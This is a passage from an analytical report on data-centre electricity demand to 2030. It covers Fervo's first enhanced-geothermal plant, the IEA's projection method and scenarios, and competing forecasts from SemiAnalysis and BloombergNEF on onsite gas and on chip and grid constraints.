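Spencer and colleagues cite two geothermal contracts with technology companies, each for up to 150 MW. Google signed a PPA with Ormat Technologies in 2026 for new capacity, and Meta signed one with Sage Geosystems, a Texan start-up. Only Meta's is clearly for next-generation technology, since Ormat's business is mainly conventional geothermal plants. Together the contracts cover up to 0.3 GW, less than 1% of the capacity in the SMR agreements.

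#### Fervo's first commercial plant

Enhanced geothermal power has nevertheless reached the market first. Spencer and colleagues expected the first commercial project, built by the American company Fervo Energy, to start supplying electricity in 2026 or 2027. Fervo's Cape Station plant in Utah sent its first power to the grid on 24 September 2026. Fervo says the first unit began commercial operation on 30 September, one day before the date in its contract. The unit reached 33 MW, excluding the power the plant itself uses, and now earns money under a PPA.

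Government data confirm that Cape Station is working. Barnard (2026), in *Fervo Has Reached Commercial Scale. What Has It Established?*, found that the plant reported 726 MWh of net generation for September, equal to only 22 hours at full power. This isn't surprising for the week a plant starts up, but it is too little to show how steadily the unit runs. Official records list its capacity as 33 MW in winter and 30 MW in summer, when warm weather makes the equipment less efficient at converting heat.

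Fervo expects to have two more units of the same size running by January 2027, bringing the first phase to about 100 MW, according to EconoTimes' *Fervo Energy Company Declares First Cape Station Unit Operational* (2026). The company says customers have contracted for 900 MW and that the development could exceed 4 GW. Fervo can add capacity in small steps and correct its methods between wells. SMR developers hope to do the same but have yet to demonstrate it.

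Fervo's Cape Station geothermal plant is mostly indirectly connected to the AI boom, though Blum (2026) linked the two in *Fervo brings the first, next-gen geothermal power to the grid*. The plant's largest known power contract, for 320 MW, is with Southern California Edison, a utility that supplies homes and businesses of all kinds.

The main uncertainty is lifetime cost. Rock conducts heat slowly, so the water can cool the area around the cracks faster than heat flows back in. A 33 MW unit whose output fell by 3% a year would produce 24 MW after ten years, unless Fervo paid for new wells. Fervo's pilot project in Nevada has supplied the grid since 2023, but Barnard examined well records from Nevada and concluded that competitive lifetime costs remained unproven. Canary Media's *In global first, a next-gen geothermal plant goes live* also lists high costs as a barrier for the industry. Patel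 (2026) reports in *Fervo's Cape Station Starts Commercial Operations, Marking Major Enhanced Geothermal Milestone* that developers still face technical and operational problems in building such plants on a large scale.

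## Projections of data-centre power to 2030

The IEA's central projection is that data centres will use about 460 TWh more electricity in 2030 than they did in 2025. Other forecasters expect much faster growth, and they disagree most about how much of the new power will bypass the grid. The small reactors that technology companies have backed will supply almost no power before 2030.

### How the IEA's model works

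Spencer and colleagues use a method that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, has developed over the past two decades. From yearly server shipments, they work out how many servers are in use and how much power each one draws. Market research firms such as IDC and Omdia supply the shipment figures, including projections for the next few years. The average power of a server is

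average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power.

Suppose an AI server draws 2 kW when idle and 10 kW at most. At 70% utilisation, it averages 7.6 kW. Cooling and other overheads raise this to 8.6 kW at a typical hyperscale site, or 75 MWh a year. In a typical company's own server room, where the overheads are much larger, the same server would account for 126 MWh a year. The model also includes storage and networking equipment, and it adds up the results by region and type of data centre.

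The IEA uses project databases only to help divide its projected global total between regions, so the duplicate and speculative requests that inflate connection queues don't affect that total. In the Middle East, for example, developers have announced almost 10 GW of data centres, but in the central projection the region's capacity grows only from 0.4 GW in 2025 to 0.7 GW in 2030.

The method has weaknesses. If the market research firms misjudge chip production, the IEA's projections will contain the same error. The IEA also applies American estimates of server lifetimes and utilisation to the whole world. And because the model counts servers when manufacturers ship them, it would overstate electricity use if many of them sat in warehouses for lack of power.

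Small changes in how heavily equipment is used also affect projected electricity consumption. The IEA expects data centres to use 48% of their installed capacity on average in 2030, the same as in 2025, even though AI servers, which tend to be busier, will make up more of the total. At 55%, the same equipment would use about 1,090 TWh in 2030 instead of 945 TWh.

#### Software efficiency

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. If simple AI text queries replaced all conventional internet searches, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. But video generation and agentic tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query.

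In a model based on server shipments, more efficient software reduces electricity use only if companies buy fewer servers or leave them idle more often, and so far they have done neither. Major AI providers reported that their active users tripled in a year and their revenue rose fivefold, while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity. Electricity use per user therefore roughly halved, although this is a crude comparison because those data centres also train models.

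### The Base Case and its alternatives

The IEA calls its central projection the Base Case. Three other cases change the assumptions about demand, efficiency and bottlenecks.

| Case | Main assumptions | Electricity use in 2030 | In 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Strong growth, limited by finance and equipment | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption; bottlenecks ease over time | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
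| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI and digital services as the Base Case, but leaner models and computing | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, weak profits, local and power-supply delays | 833 TWh | 942 TWh |

In the Base Case, electricity use by AI-focused data centres more than triples to about 465 TWh in 2030, which accounts for about two-thirds of the growth across all data centres. Yearly shipments of AI chips only a little more than double. Electricity use grows faster because each year's new servers join those already running. Spencer and colleagues describe the 2035 figures as exploratory.

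The Base Case has barely changed in a year. *Energy demand from AI*, part of the IEA's 2025 report, projected around 945 TWh, and the 2026 report's data table gives 945. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article by someone who reviewed the 2025 report while at the US State Department, describes a marginal increase to 950 TWh, which appears to be rounding.

The article says the IEA significantly revised only the Lift-Off Case, lowering its near-term projections. In 2025, the case projected that data-centre electricity use would triple between 2024 and 2030, to about 1,250 TWh. The new 2030 figure is a fifth lower because the IEA now thinks bottlenecks make such rapid growth unlikely before 2030.

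The four cases are now close together, ranging from 12% below the Base Case in 2030 to 7% above it. This range is too narrow to treat as the limits of what could happen, because if data-centre electricity use kept growing at its 2025 rate of 17% a year, it would reach about 1,050 TWh in 2030, more than in the Lift-Off Case. The Base Case needs growth of only about 14% a year, although this still means adding an average of 92 TWh a year, compared with 69 TWh in 2025.

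In the High Efficiency Case, the entire saving by 2030 comes from companies' own server rooms, which use 107 TWh instead of the Base Case's 213 TWh. Hyperscale and shared data centres use slightly more than in the Base Case. The IEA attributes the case's savings to better-sized and more efficient models and to computing on users' own devices. But at least until 2030, the case seems to depend largely on companies giving up inefficient server rooms, so it is of little use for judging what would happen if the largest AI data centres became more efficient.

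### Why higher spending did not raise the projection

The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025. For 2026, leading hyperscalers and newer cloud companies have announced $715 billion, 75% more than the year before and more than the entire American energy sector invests in a year. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that this spending and the growing number of planned projects would seem to justify a higher projection. They kept the Base Case because factories can't quickly make more equipment, even when companies have the money to buy it.

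The memory shortage limits new AI servers to about 25 GW a year through 2027, roughly the growth the Base Case already assumes. Until new memory factories open, extra spending mostly pushes up prices. A company can get more servers by outbidding its rivals for memory, but this doesn't increase the total added worldwide.

This explanation works well until about 2027 but less well after that. The Base Case implies total data-centre investment of $3.9 trillion between 2026 and 2030. If the companies in the $715 billion figure kept spending at their 2026 rate, they would spend almost $3.6 trillion over those five years, over 90% of the global total. Some of that money goes on things other than data centres, and higher chip prices mean each dollar buys less. Still, either spending will have to level off soon or the IEA has underestimated the cost or the amount of new capacity.

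The US projection looks especially cautious. US data-centre capacity grew by about 10 GW in 2025, from 42 to 52 GW, and the Base Case has it continuing to grow by about 10 GW a year, to 100 GW in 2030. Most of the projected speed-up is in China, where capacity grew by 4 GW in 2025 and would grow by almost 8 GW a year until 2030.

### Where the electricity will come from

Spencer and colleagues expect power plants to generate more than 1,000 TWh for data centres in 2030, over a third of it from renewables. These figures cover physical supply, not the power that companies contract to buy.

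| Source | Generation in 2030 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Renewables | 360 TWh | Up by more than 200 TWh |
| Natural gas | About 340 TWh | More than doubles |
| Coal | About 205 TWh (20%) | Not given |
| Nuclear | Nearly 120 TWh | Up from about 75 TWh |

If coal supplies 20% of the power, the other sources' 820 TWh is the remaining 80%, so the total is about 1,025 TWh and coal's share is about 205 TWh. Most of the coal power will be in China.

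That total is about 80 TWh more than data centres use in the Base Case. The IEA measures generation at the power plant, so the total includes the electricity that the plant uses for equipment such as pumps and fans, and the electricity lost in power lines. The IEA's demand figure excludes both, which together make up about 8% of generation.

Most of the gas power would come through the grid. The IEA expects onsite gas plants to serve 9 to 20 GW of data-centre demand in 2030. At the 70% load factor it uses in its cost calculation, they would supply 55 to 123 TWh, or about a sixth to just over a third of the 340 TWh of gas power. Building fewer onsite plants would therefore leave most of the industry's gas use in place, because utilities would burn much of the gas instead.

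The IEA projects that data centres' emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2% of the power industry's emissions worldwide. BloombergNEF estimates that all the onsite gas plants announced in the United States would emit almost as much, at 345 million tonnes a year. This suggests that the IEA expects developers to build only a small share of them.

### The disagreement over onsite gas

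The IEA projects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas plants worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. Because some of the turbines would be spares, these plants would serve 9 to 20 GW of demand. Spencer and colleagues expect onsite projects to cover 6% to 13% of the growth in American data-centre capacity. In June, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis predicted that onsite power would supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028.

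The IEA's percentages don't fit its other figures. US capacity grows by 48 GW between 2025 and 2030 in the Base Case, and 6% to 13% of that is 3 to 6 GW. If three-quarters of the 9 to 20 GW were in the United States, onsite plants would cover 14% to 31% of the growth. The IEA may have left out bridge plants that will have become backups by 2030, but it doesn't explain the difference. Even 31% is far below SemiAnalysis's forecast.

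| | IEA, April 2026 | SemiAnalysis, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New US data-centre capacity | 48 GW in total from 2025 to 2030 | 21 GW in 2026, rising to 84 GW in 2030 |
| Grid growth | Long waits, with reforms taking time | About 15 GW of firm capacity a year, rising above 20 GW |
| Equipment supply | Five-year waits for turbines | New suppliers have largely got round the turbine shortage |
| Onsite power | 9 to 20 GW of demand worldwide in 2030 | Well over half of new US data centres from 2028 |

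#### How much will be built

Total construction is the most important point of comparison between SemiAnalysis and the IEA. SemiAnalysis's 21 and 84 GW appear to be yearly additions, since it also expects developers to want more than 50 GW of onsite equipment a year by 2029. If additions rose by the same percentage each year, they would be about 21, 30, 42, 59 and 84 GW, for a total of roughly 235 GW over five years. That is almost five times the IEA's figure for the United States and twice its figure for the world.

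The two organisations measure slightly different things. The IEA counts only equipment that operators have installed, so a half-empty building counts for half its design capacity, and it subtracts servers when operators retire them. SemiAnalysis forecasts demand building by building. These differences may explain part of the gap, but surely not a factor of five.

The rest depends on chip supply. The IEA expects manufacturers to ship about 20 GW of AI servers a year worldwide by 2030, before cooling and other overheads. SemiAnalysis's projection of 84 GW for the United States alone would require about 68 GW of computing equipment, based on the IEA's estimate of American overheads. SemiAnalysis has its own model of chip production, and memory makers could build many new factories by 2030. But even if every server went to the United States, world production would have to be more than three times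 what the IEA expects.

#### How fast the grid can grow

SemiAnalysis measures new power plants by their *effective load-carrying capability*, the amount of steady demand they let the grid serve reliably. A 100 MW solar farm might count for only 20 MW because it produces nothing on a winter evening. By this measure, the American grid gains barely 15 GW a year. Spare capacity after covering peak demand and reserves is already close to zero, and SemiAnalysis expects it to turn negative by 2027.

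The forecast for onsite power follows almost directly from these numbers. In 2028, developers would add about 42 GW of data centres while the grid gained about 17 GW. Even if data centres used all of the new grid capacity, the other 25 GW, or 60%, would need onsite power. By 2030 that share would be about three-quarters.

The same grid would have no such shortfall under the IEA's demand figures. It would gain about 85 GW of firm capacity in five years, while data centres would add 48 GW of demand. Many data centres would still build onsite plants because their local lines were full or the wait was too long, but the country would run short only if other customers' demand grew by more than 37 GW. A reader could therefore accept SemiAnalysis's view of the grid and still reject its forecast for onsite power.

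SemiAnalysis's calculation also covers only firm demand, which the grid must be able to supply at all times, and leaves out data centres that agree to cut their demand for a few dozen hours a year. Norris and colleagues estimated that the United States had room for 76 GW of such flexible demand. If even a third of that were usable where developers want to build, it would delay the need for onsite power by about a year on SemiAnalysis's figures.

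#### Whether suppliers can deliver

SemiAnalysis relies on makers of engines, fuel cells and small turbines, who have not yet shown that they can deliver 50 GW a year. The IEA based its lower projection on Global Energy Monitor's project list, after discounting the list heavily.

SemiAnalysis also doubts that all the announced projects will be built. It says many leading developers are planning onsite plants of more than 5 GW in Texas, but only a few campuses of that size are "real". It sells the models behind its forecasts to investors and the industry, so outsiders can't check the calculations without paying. The IEA uses some SemiAnalysis data to check its own figures on servers, so the two sources aren't entirely separate.

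#### What developers have built so far

Cleanview's latest count, from autumn 2026, found 4.9 GW of onsite gas plants running at American data centres and another 15.8 GW under construction. If developers finish them all with the 30% to 70% of spare capacity that the IEA thinks necessary, the plants will serve 12 to 16 GW of demand. That would be a quarter to a third of the IEA's projected growth in American capacity, so its figure of 6% to 13% already looks too low. The 15 to 27 GW range fits this count better, though the top of the range now seems more likely than the bottom.

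SemiAnalysis's forecast requires a far bigger change. On the growth path above, developers would have to provide onsite power for at least 25 GW of new data centres in 2028 alone. That is about five times the combined capacity of all onsite gas plants now running, and spare units would add to it. Construction has accelerated sharply since the spring, but work has not yet begun on most of the plants the forecast requires.

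### Forecasts published since April

The IEA has published two further outlooks since its April report. *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) extends only to 2027, so it can't be used to check the 2030 projection. The IEA expects the world's electricity use to grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, up from 3% in 2025 (*Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust to recent shocks*). Data centres are one cause of this growth, along with industry, cooling, appliances and electric vehicles.

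World electricity consumption would rise by 2,100 TWh between 2025 and 2027. If data centres grew at the Base Case's average rate, they would account for about 150 TWh of that, or 7%. The update is therefore compatible with the April projection, but total demand could rise this fast even if data centres contributed much more or much less.

The IEA published the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, which includes *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), on 19 November. The scenarios in this yearly report include the IEA's data-centre projections, so a revision would normally appear there. It is unclear whether the new edition changed the 2030 total, and the April figures remain the ones to compare with other forecasts.

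A week earlier, BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) forecast that data centres would use 2,354 TWh in 2035, or 7% of the world's electricity. That is nearly twice the IEA's Base Case for that year and 44% above its Lift-Off Case. Bloomberg Philanthropies, which campaigns against fossil fuels, commissioned the research.

Part of the gap seems to come from different starting points. BloombergNEF describes its forecast of 2,354 TWh as almost a fourfold increase, which implies a starting point of about 600 TWh, compared with the IEA's 485 TWh for 2025. BloombergNEF may be counting from 2026 or including more equipment.

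The forecasts differ mostly after 2030. If electricity use grew at a steady rate from either starting point to BloombergNEF's 2035 figure, it would reach roughly 1,070 to 1,190 TWh in 2030, which is 13% to 26% above the Base Case. Growth at 2025's rate of 17% a year for a decade would take the IEA's 485 TWh to about 2,330 TWh, so BloombergNEF's forecast requires growth to continue at about that rate but not to accelerate. In the Base Case, growth slows to less than 5% a year after 2030. That is a strong assumption, given that Spencer and colleagues expect the physical bottlenecks to ease by then and say demand could be higher.

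### Power or chips

The forecasts differ partly because analysts disagree about which shortage will limit construction first. Evidence from early 2026 points to chips, since memory was expensive and inventories were very low. If power had been the greater constraint worldwide, unsold memory should have piled up. Investors seem to have drawn the same conclusion, as the share prices of cloud companies and chip designers stalled or fell after October 2025, while those of chip manufacturers kept rising.

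Low stocks at memory makers don't show whether customers can use what they buy. A cloud company might store finished servers for months while it waits for a substation. But few companies would do this on a large scale for long, because AI chips are so expensive and newer models arrive so often.

Chips are also easier to move than power. If Virginia's grid is full, a company can send its servers to Texas, Ohio or Malaysia. A local power shortage therefore affects where data centres open before it affects how many open worldwide, whereas the memory shortage affects every site at once.

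In the United States, the limits set by chip supply and grid capacity are already close to each other. The country accounted for about 59% of the world's growth in data-centre capacity in 2025. With the same share of the 25 GW of AI servers that memory makers can support, it would get about 15 GW a year, or 19 GW with cooling and other overheads. That is close to SemiAnalysis's figure of 21 GW for 2026. The grid gains about 15 GW of firm capacity a year, which data centres have to share with other customers. Although data centres seldom draw their full rated power, some still need onsite power plants or flexible grid connections to use all the chips available.

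Power is likely to become a tighter limit than memory in the United States later in the decade. Memory factories started during the shortage should be producing by 2028, but large turbines ordered in 2026 won't start running until about 2031, and new transmission lines can take longer. The IEA's timeline of bottlenecks also shows the memory shortage easing well before grid constraints do.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that the grid can't keep up, but don't think this will stop the build-out. They call headlines about data-centre delays "often overblown" and expect developers to generate their own power where utilities can't supply it. On this view, a shortage of grid power makes data centres more expensive and more dependent on gas but doesn't much reduce their number.

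Onsite power makes economic sense because its extra cost is small compared with the value of opening a data centre earlier. But paying more doesn't guarantee an air permit, a pipeline or a mechanic. SemiAnalysis is probably right that power won't stop construction at the pace the IEA expects, but the claim is mostly untested at four or five times that pace.

Companies could also run short of money before they run short of power or chips. Spencer and colleagues report that investment will absorb almost all the cash that the largest cloud companies generate in 2026. Normally cash-rich AI companies borrowed about $200 billion in 2025, and by February 2026 the newer cloud companies had lost almost all their stock-market gains since March 2025. If lenders lost confidence, companies would cancel orders for chips and turbines, and the IEA's Headwinds Case would become more likely.

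A rise in stocks of memory chips would be an early sign that chips were no longer the main limit. If AI spending was still growing and waits for grid connections were still long, a power shortage would be the most likely cause of the rise.
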